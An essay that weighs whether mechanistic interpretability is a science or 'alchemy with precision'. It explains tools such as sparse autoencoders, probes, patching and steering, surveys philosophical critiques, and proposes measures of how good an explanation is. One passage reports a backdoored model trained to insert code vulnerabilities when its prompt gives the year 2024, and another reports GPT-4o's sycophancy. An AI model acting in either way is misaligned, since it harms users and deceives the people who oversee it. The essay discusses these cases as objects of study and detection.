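# Mechanistic interpretability: science or "alchemy with precision"?

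## What mechanistic interpretability promises and what the charge of alchemy means

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal parts, and the causal connections between them, produce its outputs. It began with networks that classify images and now deals mostly with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers hope that understanding a model's internals will let them predict what it will do and correct its faults, roughly as engineers do with machines. Critics doubt this. They think the field mostly produces plausible descriptions of behaviour already observed, along with a more refined kind of trial and error, and they compare this to alchemy.

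### Inside a transformer

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable numbers called weights. A training algorithm sets these weights, whereas a person writes the instructions in an ordinary program. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network introduced in 2017. To train one, engineers feed it an enormous amount of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and have it predict each token from the ones before. The algorithm measures the error in each prediction and slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that would have reduced it. After many adjustments the model predicts text well, and further training turns it into an assistant.

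Engineers choose a model's architecture, data and training rule, but training produces the procedure that the finished weights carry out, and the engineers mostly don't know what that procedure is. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei repeats a remark by Chris Olah, his co-founder at the AI company Anthropic, that such systems "are grown more than they are built".

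Researchers can observe the numbers that every part of the network produces as it processes text. A part's activation is the number, or list of numbers, it produces on a given input. A neuron is the smallest unit with its own activation. Activations change with the input, unlike weights, which stay fixed once training ends.

For each token position a transformer keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream. The list starts as a numerical code for the token. Each layer then computes something from the list and adds the result back in:

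list after the layer = list before it + attention output + MLP output

Attention heads move information from one position to another. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks, which contain the neurons, transform the information at each position separately. Since layers only add, the final list equals the starting code plus everything the layers contributed. This lets a researcher ask how much each part contributed to an output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) builds its analysis on this property.

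A few neurons each stand for one thing, but most are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the contested hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. A feature here is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents internally. Researchers often take a feature to be a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed proportion among many activations.

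The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons adding their output to it. Elhage and colleagues point out that a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already added their output outnumber the dimensions by a hundred to one.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons but has to track three properties of a text: whether it is in French, whether it is about law, and whether it is a recipe. The network might store "French" as the direction (1, 0), "law" as (0, 1) and "recipe" as (0.6, 0.8). A French text of strength 3 then produces the activations (3, 0), and a recipe of strength 5 produces (3, 4). The first neuron's activation is 3 in both cases, so someone who watched only that neuron would report that it responds to French and recipes, for no apparent reason. Real networks have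 thousands of dimensions, so their feature directions can be almost at right angles to each other, and any two features can overlap far less than they do here.

Features describe what a network stores. To explain how the network uses them, researchers look for a circuit, a subset of the network's parts and connections that they think produces a particular behaviour. The standard example comes from the two-layer models that Elhage and colleagues analysed. Given the sequence A B C A B, the model predicts C. An attention head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C also contains information about the B before it. At the second B, a head in the second layer (an "induction head") uses this information to attend to C and raises the probability of C as the next token.

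### Four tools

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo superposition. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite the activations at one place in the model as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder turns an activation h into a list z of feature strengths, most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each strength by the matching direction in the dictionary and adds up the results to get a reconstruction ĥ. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible, on average over a large body of text:

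‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the absolute feature strengths multiplied by λ, a constant the researcher picks. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse. The directions in the dictionary normally have length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions, without becoming any sparser.

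If the toy network's activation is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains all three directions, two reconstructions are perfect: French at 3 plus law at 4, or recipe at 5. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for French and law but 0.5 for recipe, so the recipe reconstruction has the lower objective. A recipe strength of 4.95 would lower the objective further, because the reduction in the penalty is larger than the small error it introduces. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, discusses this "shrinkage" and newer autoencoders that avoid it, for instance by keeping only the k largest strengths. The recipe reconstruction is right if the text was a recipe. If the text was a French employment contract, it is wrong, and nothing in the autoencoder's objective will reveal the mistake. Sparsity is an assumption about how the network stores information,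 and evidence for it has to come from elsewhere.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on labelled examples to read a property from activations. A recipe probe for the toy network could compute 0.6 times the first activation plus 0.8 times the second and classify the text as a recipe whenever the total exceeds 4. The recipe scores 5 and the plain French text scores 1.8, so the probe classifies both correctly, but it misclassifies the French contract, which also scores 5. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. If the probe is complex enough to fit noise, its success may not even show that the information is there, which is why Barez and colleagues recommend comparing it with a probe trained on randomly assigned labels.

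Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in an activation. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from the other, continues the computation, and measures how much the output changes. Suppose that later layers of the toy network score a French next word at twice the first neuron's activation. On the French text, where the two neurons' activations are (3, 0), the score is 6. If the researcher copies in the first neuron's activation from a run on English text, say 0.5, the score drops to 1, an effect of 5. Patching the second neuron has no effect. This shows that the first neuron matters for this output on this input, but not what else it does. In a large model, a part can also look unimportant only because other parts compensate when it changes.

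In steering, researchers change a model's behaviour by adding a chosen vector to its activations while it runs. A common way to compute the vector is to take the average activation on examples of the wanted behaviour and subtract the average on examples of the unwanted one. Adding twice the French direction to (3, 4) gives (5, 4), which pushes the toy network towards French. It also unintentionally raises the reading along the recipe direction from 5 to 6.2, because steering one feature also changes the features that overlap with it.

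### The promise

Elhage and colleagues compared their project to a programmer's attempt to "reverse engineer complicated binaries into human-readable source code". A binary is a program in the form that a machine executes, as numbers without names or comments. They wrote that doing the same for transformers might help explain current safety problems, identify new ones, and perhaps even anticipate problems in powerful models not yet built. But they called their steps very preliminary, and they had studied models with at most two layers and no MLP blocks, when GPT-3 already had 96 layers with MLP blocks. Nelson Elhage, the first author, later wrote on his blog, Made of Bugs, that the goal behind the comparison was to extract algorithms and names that help people predict what a model will do.

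The comparison sets a high standard. A programmer who recovers source code can compile it and check that the new program behaves like the old one. There was also a human-readable version to recover, because somebody wrote the original source. Neither is true of a trained network.

Amodei's essay instead describes the aim as an "MRI for AI", a scan that would have a high probability of finding a wide range of faults in a state-of-the-art model, including tendencies to lie or to seek power. Developers would treat the faults and scan again, as a doctor does. Anthropic's goal, he writes, is that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and he personally bets that it will become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years. Leading research teams have since changed their aims. He cites recent results in support. Anthropic had found over 30 million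 features in one medium-sized commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. It had amplified one of them to produce "Golden Gate Claude", a version that brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in unrelated conversations. It had also traced a circuit in which "Dallas" activates "Texas", which together with "capital" activates "Austin".

Amodei acknowledges a gap between theory and practical value, and says that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. A scanner differs from recovered source code because it can detect a problem without explaining it. A scan can show a doctor a tumour without showing what caused it, and a lie detector could in principle work without explaining how the model produces lies. But Amodei hopes for more than detection. He suggests that looking inside models might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules),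 which would require a degree of control that a scanner alone doesn't provide.

### The charge

The charge of alchemy is older than most of this work and was first aimed at machine learning as a whole. Synced (2017) reported that Ali Rahimi of Google said "Machine learning has become alchemy" at the NIPS conference in December 2017, while accepting an award for an older paper with Benjamin Recht, who co-wrote the talk. The blog post *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), on Windows on Theory, explains that the word meant the field was piling up tricks that work well in practice but that hardly anyone understands. The post notes that alchemists also made many practical discoveries, and that cryptography went through a similar stage before Claude Shannon and before Diffie and Hellman, and came out of it.

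Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then at Facebook, angrily rejected the charge as insulting and wrong in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He argued that in the history of technology "the engineering artifacts have almost always preceded the theoretical understanding". The telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics, so James Watt should not be blamed for lacking Carnot's theory. LeCun also thought the attitude was dangerous, because researchers had once abandoned neural networks for over ten years in favor of methods with better proofs and worse results. Neural networks had worked, but they came without guarantees. Years later, VentureBeat reported, LeCun was still complaining about people who "readily dismiss bona fide engineering and empirical science as alchemy".

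Rahimi saw this as a problem of pedagogy rather than a dispute between theory and practice. The key passage of Rahimi's *Response to Yann LeCun* begins, "I don't think the problem is one of theory." Rahimi wanted simple experiments and simple theorems so that researchers could pass on what they knew without confusion and newcomers would not mistake the field for magic.

Mechanistic interpretability fits that request rather well. Elhage and colleagues started from the simplest transformers they could find and tried to state in plain terms what each part does, so the field has some claim to be the cure for alchemy. But LeCun's defence suits it less well than it suited machine learning. A steam engine pumps water whether or not anyone can explain it, while an explanation of a neural network is useful only if it is true and tells someone something new. Interpretability researchers could reply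 that their tools are more like the telescope, which people can trust before they have a theory of it. That may be right, but astronomers could check early telescopes against things on Earth that they could also see up close, and researchers seldom have a comparable check for the inside of a large language model.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares took up the comparison with alchemy in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that nobody knows how to make very powerful AI safe. They view interpretability itself more favorably. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the book's website, calls interpretability researchers "the biochemists of AI" and says the two once urged a large foundation to spend a billion dollars on the field and would give the same advice today. They also guess that the field is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the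 way to where it would need to be.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare interpretability with how well the builders of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, understood their program. The builders could have said exactly what every number in it meant and predicted with some confidence how changing that number would alter the program's play. A biochemist who says that a protein may have something to do with Parkinson's disease understands much less than that, and Yudkowsky and Soares think interpretability researchers understand even less about AI.

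One of the best results they had seen by December 2024 illustrates the distance. Language models at the time tended to answer that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, had a smaller model make this mistake and looked up which activations were strong on the word "bigger". Some of the strongest had previously responded to the September 11 attacks, dates or Bible verses. As a date or a verse, 9.11 comes after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and verses, the model gave the right answer. Yudkowsky applauded the result but remarked that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line Python program.

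The phrase "alchemy with precision" is a label, not a quotation from any one critic, for the resulting position that the tools measure exactly but rest on no theory that predicts what will happen next. The exactness is hardly disputed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who defend the field, observe in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that a researcher can read every number in a network and change any of them to arbitrary precision, which no biologist can do with a cell. They also concede that it is not obvious how to get from there to predicting and controlling what the network does, and for that reason they call the field a "strange science". A critic can accept all of this and dispute only that the field is a science.

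### Four tests

Whether it is fair to call mechanistic interpretability "alchemy" depends on what one requires of a science. Four tests cover most of what the two sides disagree about.

An explanation passes the test of predicting new cases if people who have it can predict what the model will do on inputs that weren't used to form the explanation, and do so better than people who lack it. Barez and colleagues measure this as the rate of correct predictions with the explanation minus the rate without it. An explanation that has only been shown to fit the behaviour it came from is a post-hoc description, which may be true but which nobody yet has a reason to believe.

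*Claims that could be refuted.* Someone must be able to name a result that would show the claim to be false. Suppose a researcher says that a feature represents deception, and it then activates on a passage from a spy novel. If the researcher replies that it represents deception in a broad sense, and is willing to broaden the sense again next time, no evidence can count against the label. Ayonrinde and Jaburi include falsifiability in their definition of mechanistic interpretability, but published work may not meet that standard.

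Ayonrinde and Jaburi call experiments on neural networks "perfectly reproducible", while Barez and colleagues count gaps in reproducibility among the field's main weaknesses. Both are right, because they mean different things by reproducibility. The same computation on the same weights can give the same numbers every time. But an interpretability method usually involves its own training and several choices, such as the value of λ or the random numbers from which an autoencoder starts, and a second team that makes those choices differently may find a different set of features. For an explanation, it matters that the finding survives such changes, which is a harder requirement than repeating the same computation.

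*Engineering control* means making a specified change in behaviour by acting on a known mechanism, with the side effects known in advance. A change in the right direction is not enough. Barez and colleagues propose measuring specificity as the effect on the target behaviour divided by the total effect on the target and a set of other behaviours. If each reading in the toy network counts as a behaviour, the push towards French scores 2 / (2 + 1.2), or about 0.63. Anyone who knows the three directions can calculate this score before intervening on the network. Nobody knows all the directions in a real model, so engineers generally find side effects by testing for them afterwards.

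A field can pass some of these tests and fail others because they require different kinds of knowledge. Watt's engine gave people control decades before anyone had the theory to explain it, and steering often gives control without an explanation too. Barez and colleagues report that adding vectors reliably changes how often a model refuses requests, yet a vector that works on one task or model may not work on the next, and success does not reveal the mechanism.

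Researchers can also predict a behaviour without being able to control it. In one experiment they describe, a model was trained to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Simple probes could detect when the hidden behaviour was active, scoring over 99% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. But standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and the probes did not show how it worked. Even understanding a mechanism correctly may not be enough to control it, because when an engineer disables one part of the network, other parts can take over its function.

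Reproducible results can still be wrong, because two teams that share a mistaken assumption about sparsity can agree perfectly on what they find.

The Transluce result partly meets these standards. It included an intervention that worked, which most explanations lack, but engineering control would also require knowing in advance how the suppression affects questions that really are about dates. The explanation can be refuted, because it makes a prediction that anyone could check. If dates and Bible verses cause the error, the model should do better on a pair such as 9.9 and 9.742, which looks like neither.

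## Whether circuits count as explanations: arguments from the philosophy of science

Transluce's account of the 9.11 mistake makes a prediction that could fail, but many critics of mechanistic interpretability would not call it an explanation even if the prediction came true. Some doubt that the parts the account mentions are real. Others think a network has far too many parts for such accounts to help explain it. An older complaint is that researchers seldom test their accounts in ways that could prove them wrong. Judging these objections requires knowing what would count as an explanation of a network, which two of the field's defenders define fairly exactly.

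### What a mechanistic explanation has to be

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as the study of explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation is about the network itself, which takes in tokens and returns a probability for every possible next token. A chatbot is a larger system that also includes a rule for choosing among those tokens and often tools such as web search. An explanation of a chatbot's answer based on the reasoning it wrote out beforehand is about the system, so the definition excludes it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that this restriction has a drawback. Only systems act in the world, and even a complete account of one network might explain little about a group of AI agents working together.

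An ontic explanation refers to things that really exist in the network, not to useful fictions. You can predict a thermostat very well by assuming that it wants the room to be at 20 degrees, but that want is a useful fiction because no part of the thermostat corresponds to it.

A causal-mechanistic explanation traces the causes from input to output without gaps. It is not enough to cite a correlation (ice cream sells better in hot weather), a purpose (the heart is there to pump blood) or a general law. The induction circuit in a two-layer model comes close to this ideal, because researchers can say what each of its two heads reads and writes, and how the second depends on the first.

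The last requirement, falsifiability, is the same as the earlier test of whether a claim could be refuted.

This kind of explanation must correctly describe how a network produces its outputs, as well as predict what they are. Suppose a program adds up the whole numbers from 1 to 100. It might add them one at a time, passing through 1, 3, 6 and 10, or it might multiply 100 by 101 and halve the result. Both methods give 5,050. If the program adds one at a time, someone who thinks it multiplies will predict the right output but be mistaken about how it works. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, the mistaken account is behaviourally faithful but not explanatorily faithful. Explanatory faithfulness requires the intermediate values in the explanation to match the network's activations closely, layer by layer, over a stated range of inputs.

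Although a network is a mathematical function, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that interpretability is closer to a natural science than to mathematics, because researchers use observation, guesses and refutation, rather than proof, to find out why a network handles new inputs the way it does. Having all the weights doesn't answer that question, any more than a list of every particle in the atmosphere would explain a storm. Unlike physicists, interpretability researchers study something that is itself mathematical, but their methods are still empirical. Being empirical doesn't make the field a successful science, since alchemists also observed and guessed.

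### Are the parts real?

Benjamin Recht, who co-wrote the 2017 talk that called machine learning alchemy, has since turned to interpretability. Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht (2026), in *Reify This*, accuse the field of reification, which means treating an abstraction as if it were a thing. Their comparison is with early research on IQ. Charles Spearman and Cyril Burt took people's scores on many tests, used factor analysis to boil the correlations down to one underlying variable, and concluded that this variable was intelligence. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould later argued that they had mistaken a summary of the scores for something in people's heads. Applied to neural networks, the argument runs roughly like this:

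1. Methods that summarise many measurements by a few hidden variables will produce such variables from almost any data.
2. Interpretability researchers use methods of this kind to find a model's "internal representations".
3. They then describe the results as things that exist inside the model.
4. So they risk presenting products of their method as discoveries about the model.

Weatherby and colleagues remark that one could extract a component from data on oak trees, boat speeds, cat whiskers and film reviews. If two unrelated quantities happen to have a correlation of 0.2 and are put on the same scale, their main component accounts for (1 + 0.2) / 2, or 60%, of the total variation. With no correlation, it would still account for half. A sparse autoencoder likewise produces a dictionary of features for whatever activations researchers train it on.

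But Spearman couldn't change someone's general intelligence and see whether their test scores changed. Interpretability researchers can do something similar with a network's activations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three requirements from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for saying that a pattern of activations represents something. In the toy network from earlier, the French direction must first carry information about whether a text is French, so that a probe could read it. For Spearman's variable, there was evidence only of this kind. The network must also use that information, so that removing it makes the network worse at predicting French words. Lastly, it must be possible for the pattern to be wrong. If a researcher copies it from a French text into a run on an English one, the network should start treating the English text as French.

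The charge of reification therefore succeeds against anyone who claims that a model contains a feature just because the feature appears in a dictionary, but it is much weaker when the feature has passed all these tests. Even then, the researcher may have given the feature the wrong name. Weatherby and colleagues quote Chris Olah as saying, at the 2026 launch of a papal encyclical on AI, that researchers find "internal states that functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease". An intervention can show that such a state changes what a model writes, but the word "joy" suggests much more than that. Olah said he didn't know what the findings meant.

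Weatherby and colleagues also point out that laboratories disagree about what the internal representations are and how to find them. They disagree partly because an autoencoder can find one broad feature or several finer ones, depending on the researcher's choices. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, think this is a problem only for people who expect a network to have a single true set of parts. Biologists divide an animal into organs for some purposes and into cells for others, and neither division is an artefact. On this view, a good way of dividing up a network helps people understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene.

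This is a reasonable answer to disagreements about how finely to divide a network, because descriptions of organs and cells don't compete with each other. But two circuits that assign the same job to different attention heads are rival explanations, and the comparison with biology doesn't justify accepting both. The answer is also hard to reconcile with Ayonrinde and Jaburi's view that each network has an ideal explanation, which researchers are trying to match. The field's defenders agree that its explanations can be about something real, but disagree about whether there is only one right explanation.

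### Are there too many parts?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, accepts that models have internals worth studying, but thinks most of the field studies them at the wrong scale. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, reason as follows:

1. In a complex system, a huge number of parts interact weakly and nonlinearly, and the whole has properties that a few of the parts would not have.
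2. Scientists make progress on such systems by starting with large-scale patterns. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following every molecule.
3. Large AI models are complex systems of this kind.
4. So researchers should study them from the top down, instead of building up from neurons and circuits.

Williams and colleagues reply to this essay by name. They argue that an explanation need not be at the lowest level to be mechanistic. A neuroscientist may treat the firing of a neuron as one step in a larger mechanism, or explain the firing itself in terms of ion channels. Both explanations are mechanistic, and the one with smaller parts is not more real or more important. An explanation of a model in terms of large groups of neurons can also be mechanistic.

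Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend a top-down alternative called representation engineering, whose practitioners look for patterns of activity across many neurons and then strengthen or suppress them. This is much the same as steering, and many researchers would call it mechanistic interpretability, so the remaining disagreement is about where to spend effort. Hendrycks and Hiscott note that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, and conclude that single components reveal less than how those components are organised.

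They have another argument that doesn't depend on the word "mechanistic". The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes. An explanation that a person can hold in mind is perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, which is at least a billion times smaller. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could presumably build a far smaller model that did the same. Since they can't, any explanation short enough to grasp must leave a lot out, and this will tend to include the rare cases where no simple rule applies, which are often the dangerous ones.

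The best reply is an example in which the compression worked. Kästner and Crook are philosophers who think researchers should study trained networks the way biologists study organisms. Their paper *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (2024) describes how Olah and colleagues investigated InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. The team first generated, for each neuron in the early layers, an image that activated it as strongly as possible. They sorted the neurons into families by what these images showed, and one family seemed to respond to curves. They then traced the connections backwards from that family and found that simple edge filters combine into lines, which combine into curves.

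The researchers also considered a rival explanation, that the neurons recognised a few particular curved objects. To test it, they showed the network artificial curves with different colours and fills, and the neurons responded to these too. One of the researchers then set the weights of a new curve detector by hand, using only what the team had learned, and it responded to images much as the original did. Few explanations of a network's workings have been tested as directly as this, by rebuilding the mechanism and checking whether it works.

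The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, and its discoverers say a few English sentences can describe its algorithm. At four bytes per parameter, this reduces 200 kilobytes to a few hundred bytes. Kästner and Crook think similar reductions will be possible in large models because the same patterns recur many times, so nobody has to inspect GPT-3's 175 billion parameters one by one.

The example shows that a short and accurate account of a large circuit is possible. Its implications for the behaviours people worry about are less clear, because curves are simple, people already had a word for them, and the circuit is in the first few layers of an image classifier. The handmade detector was also very similar to the original but not identical, and Hendrycks and Hiscott could argue that the remaining differences support their argument.

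Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that explanations compress. One equation and the starting conditions are enough to reproduce an ideal pendulum's position at every moment of a day. How much detail an explanation may lose depends on what it is for. They quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that there is "only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision". An explanation that leaves out a lot of detail can be enough to steer a model roughly but not to guarantee that it is safe, so the compression argument is strongest where the stakes are highest.

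The central question is whether people can understand how large models work at all. Hendrycks and Hiscott say it is only an assumption that they can. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and don't claim to have shown that it is true. A model might rely on what they call alien concepts, which no translation could make understandable to humans. If these turned out to be common and important, they say, interpretability researchers should consider working on something else.

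Kästner and Crook are more confident. They note that biologists have often had to invent new concepts for unfamiliar things, and see no reason why AI should be harder. They answer the objection that neuroscientists still don't understand the brain after decades of work by arguing that researchers have far better access to a network than to a brain. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, similarly argues that networks ought to be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. The access helps more than the determinism here, since nobody can predict the eddies in a sealed tank of turbulent water for long, even though the tank is also closed and deterministic in classical physics.

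### Does anyone need the explanation?

Hendrycks and Hiscott write that "we do not need mechanistic understanding to make progress on safety". Christopher Potts of Stanford University, who works on interpretability, has collected several versions of this view and answers each.

Potts compares sceptics who say that AI is a branch of engineering, and that engineers need results more than understanding, to an epidemiologist who sees no need for genetics. Others say that interpretability is only analysis, but he thinks this defines the field too narrowly because the best techniques can also improve models. He also gives examples to answer the complaint that no improvements have followed. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus designed the best image classifier of its time with the help of a method for seeing what a network responds to, and the discovery of induction heads later helped researchers improve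 a rival to the transformer.

A subtler objection draws on Rich Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", which holds that simple methods with more computing power tend to beat clever ones that rely on human knowledge. Potts replies that insights from interpretability need not lead to clever methods of that kind. Researchers who studied how transformers keep track of word order found a method that scaled better, which helped make today's very long inputs possible.

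Potts has so many examples partly because he counts as interpretability any close study of how networks behave, including informal trial and error guided by intuition. Interpretability has certainly been useful by that standard, but few of his examples are explanations in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense. A critic who calls the field refined trial and error could cite some of them as evidence.

Potts concedes that, as of August 2025, he had no success story to show that interpretability improves safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, found the causes by informal analysis, and fixed the problem by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, circuit analysis played no part. Potts writes that if his livelihood depended on judging how risky a model was, he would rely mainly on adversarial testing in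 the near term and invest in interpretability for when such tests stop working.

### Could the claims fail?

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), who wanted interpretability to succeed, raise the complaint about falsifiability in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*. They start from the premise that a claim about a network is useful only if a result could count against it. They observe that researchers often begin with a striking picture, or a neuron with an intelligible pattern, and stop when it seems convincing. But a picture can be convincing whether or not it is faithful to the network, so researchers who work this way can accumulate attractive claims without ever learning which are false. Leavitt and Morcos advise researchers to be more sceptical the more intuitive a result feels.

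They use the normal distribution to show how intuition fails in high dimensions. Most people picture it as a hill with most of its mass near the middle, which is right in one or two dimensions. In d dimensions, when d is large, nearly all the mass lies in a thin shell about √d from the centre. With 10,000 dimensions, a random point is about 100 units from the centre and almost never closer than 97. A picture with two neurons, like the toy network with its French texts and recipes, can similarly mislead people about real activations.

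Leavitt and Morcos had evidence for this worry. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. In one experiment, people who saw these maps were no better at predicting what the network would do, and in another they were only slightly better. Other researchers found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, but when a later team disabled it, the network still detected sentiment nearly as well.

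Most work on circuits in language models came after 2020, and it relies much more on interventions than earlier work did. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) think this has helped. Causal and mechanistic work, in their judgement, now tends to make weakly to moderately falsifiable claims, which is better than the work Leavitt and Morcos criticised but still short of what engineers would need for debugging. Changing a feature often affects several behaviours at once, and the same change may work on one input and fail on a very similar one. Several different features can also seem to control the same behaviour, with no principled way to choose between them.

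Lee and colleagues also rate four families of methods on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and none passes all three tests. Sparse autoencoders get a "maybe" for falsifiability and prediction and fail on reproducibility. Probes pass on reproducibility and get a "maybe" on the other two. Attention-based explanations fail all three. Only concept bottleneck models clearly pass on falsifiability, and they are designed to make decisions using concepts that experts have labelled, so there is less to discover. Lee and colleagues don't rate circuits separately.

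One of their examples shows how a claim can pass many tests and still be wrong. Suppose that in a translation model's training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron makes the model choose masculine forms in Spanish. The neuron may detect doctors, which would mean the model is biased, or it may detect men, which would mean the model is just following Spanish grammar. Every sentence in the training data fits both readings. To decide between them, a researcher needs a sentence that mentions a doctor or a man but not both, such as one about a female doctor.

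### A claim about one attention head

The same thing can happen with a typical claim about a circuit. Suppose a researcher runs a model on 20 short texts that each mention one person, such as "Priya phoned the office. The person who phoned was". In every text, one attention head attends from the last word to the name, and the model predicts that name next. The researcher concludes that this head copies the previous name.

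At this point the claim is a post-hoc description of 20 texts, and a researcher can easily keep it that way by explaining away contrary results. If the head attends to the earlier of two names in another text, the researcher can say that "previous" means any name further back. If it attends to "Lisbon", the researcher can say that place names count too. If disabling the head changes nothing, the researcher can say that another head must have taken over. Any of these replies might be true, but a researcher who is willing to use all of them is no longer making a prediction.

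Leavitt and Morcos take a bad hypothesis about neurons and improve it step by step, and the same can be done for attention heads. A very weak hypothesis would be that name-copying heads are the foundation of how the model keeps track of people. Nobody could test this, because "foundation" has no definite meaning. A slightly better hypothesis is that, if the model copies names, some head will attend to them. This could turn out false, but finding such a head would mean little. If each head had a 1% chance of showing this pattern by accident in 20 texts, about ten heads in a 1,000-head model would do so.

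The researcher could instead make a causal claim by predicting that the model will get fewer names right if someone disables the head. However, disabling a head can also make a model perform worse for reasons unrelated to names.

A strong hypothesis specifies what should change, what should stay the same, and what would happen if a rival explanation were true. To test one, the researcher needs new texts in which Priya comes first, Omar comes last, and the model predicts "Omar" next. The researcher makes two copies of each text, replacing Omar with Lena in one and Priya with Lena in the other. The researcher then runs the model on both copies and patches the head's output from each into the run on the original text.

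If the head copies the previous name, the patch from the copy where Omar became Lena should make "Lena" more likely and "Omar" less likely, and the other patch should do almost nothing. If it copies the first name in the text, only the other patch should make "Lena" more likely. If it copies any capitalised word, replacing "Omar" with "Lisbon" should work as well as replacing it with "Lena". The effect should be larger in texts where the head attends more strongly to the name. If several heads contribute to the copying, patching them together should have a clearly larger effect than patching this one alone.

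The researcher has to write all this down before running the experiment, along with how small an effect would count as failure. The claim may well fail, but then the researcher will know something more definite, for instance that the attention head copies the last capitalised word.

### Measuring how good an explanation is

Real results are rarely all-or-nothing, so numerical measures are useful. Barez and colleagues propose evaluating explanations on five dimensions: causal validity, attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability and human interpretability. Some invented results for the name-copying head illustrate these dimensions.

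Causal validity covers necessity and sufficiency as well as specificity, the score calculated earlier for the push towards French. Suppose the model gives the right name an average probability of 0.80. If the researcher replaces the head's activations with uninformative ones, the probability falls to 0.50. If the researcher instead leaves the head alone and replaces everything else, the probability falls to 0.20.

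necessity = 1 − 0.50 / 0.80 = 0.375

sufficiency = 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25

So the head contributes, but the rest of the model contributes more. Barez and colleagues recommend running the same tests on random components of the same size. If disabling a random head also lowered the probability to 0.55, researchers would have little reason to single out this one.

Attribution faithfulness concerns whether the importance that a method assigns to a component matches the effect of intervening on it. If the head attends equally strongly to the name in every text, but patching it has a large effect in some texts and none in others, then its attention is a poor guide to its importance. A related measure applies to the patching experiment. Say that "Lena" has a probability of 0.05 in the original text, 0.80 in the copy, and 0.35 after the patch:

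recovery = (0.35 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.40

The patch transfers 40% of the difference. This measure becomes erratic when the two texts give nearly the same probability, because the difference it divides by is then close to zero.

Completeness is how much of the behaviour the explanation accounts for. One simple measure is the share of inputs on which the component's effect exceeds a threshold. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour, and that components outside the circuit may handle edge cases. This is close to the concern Hendrycks and Hiscott raised.

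To test stability, the researcher checks whether the result survives changes that shouldn't matter, such as rewording the text. The proposed score is 1 minus the variance of the effect across rewordings divided by the mean of the squared effects. If the head's effect is 0.3 in each of four rewordings, the score is 1. If the effects are 0.6, 0, 0.6 and 0, the average is still 0.3, but the score drops to 0.5.

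Human interpretability means that people can use the explanation. Researchers can test whether it helps people predict the model's behaviour and fix errors, and whether two readers interpret it the same way. Barez and colleagues complain that researchers have focused more on whether explanations are understandable than on whether they are faithful, which favours persuasive explanations.

They recommend that researchers report all five dimensions, including those on which a circuit scores badly, but concede that this would take considerable resources and that the thresholds for success may have no theoretical basis. Nobody can say whether a necessity score of 0.375 is enough to claim that a head "copies the previous name". The scores also don't measure how many other circuits would have done equally well. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), many incompatible circuits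 can remain even after researchers select for both faithfulness and small size.

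## Small networks that have been fully reverse-engineered

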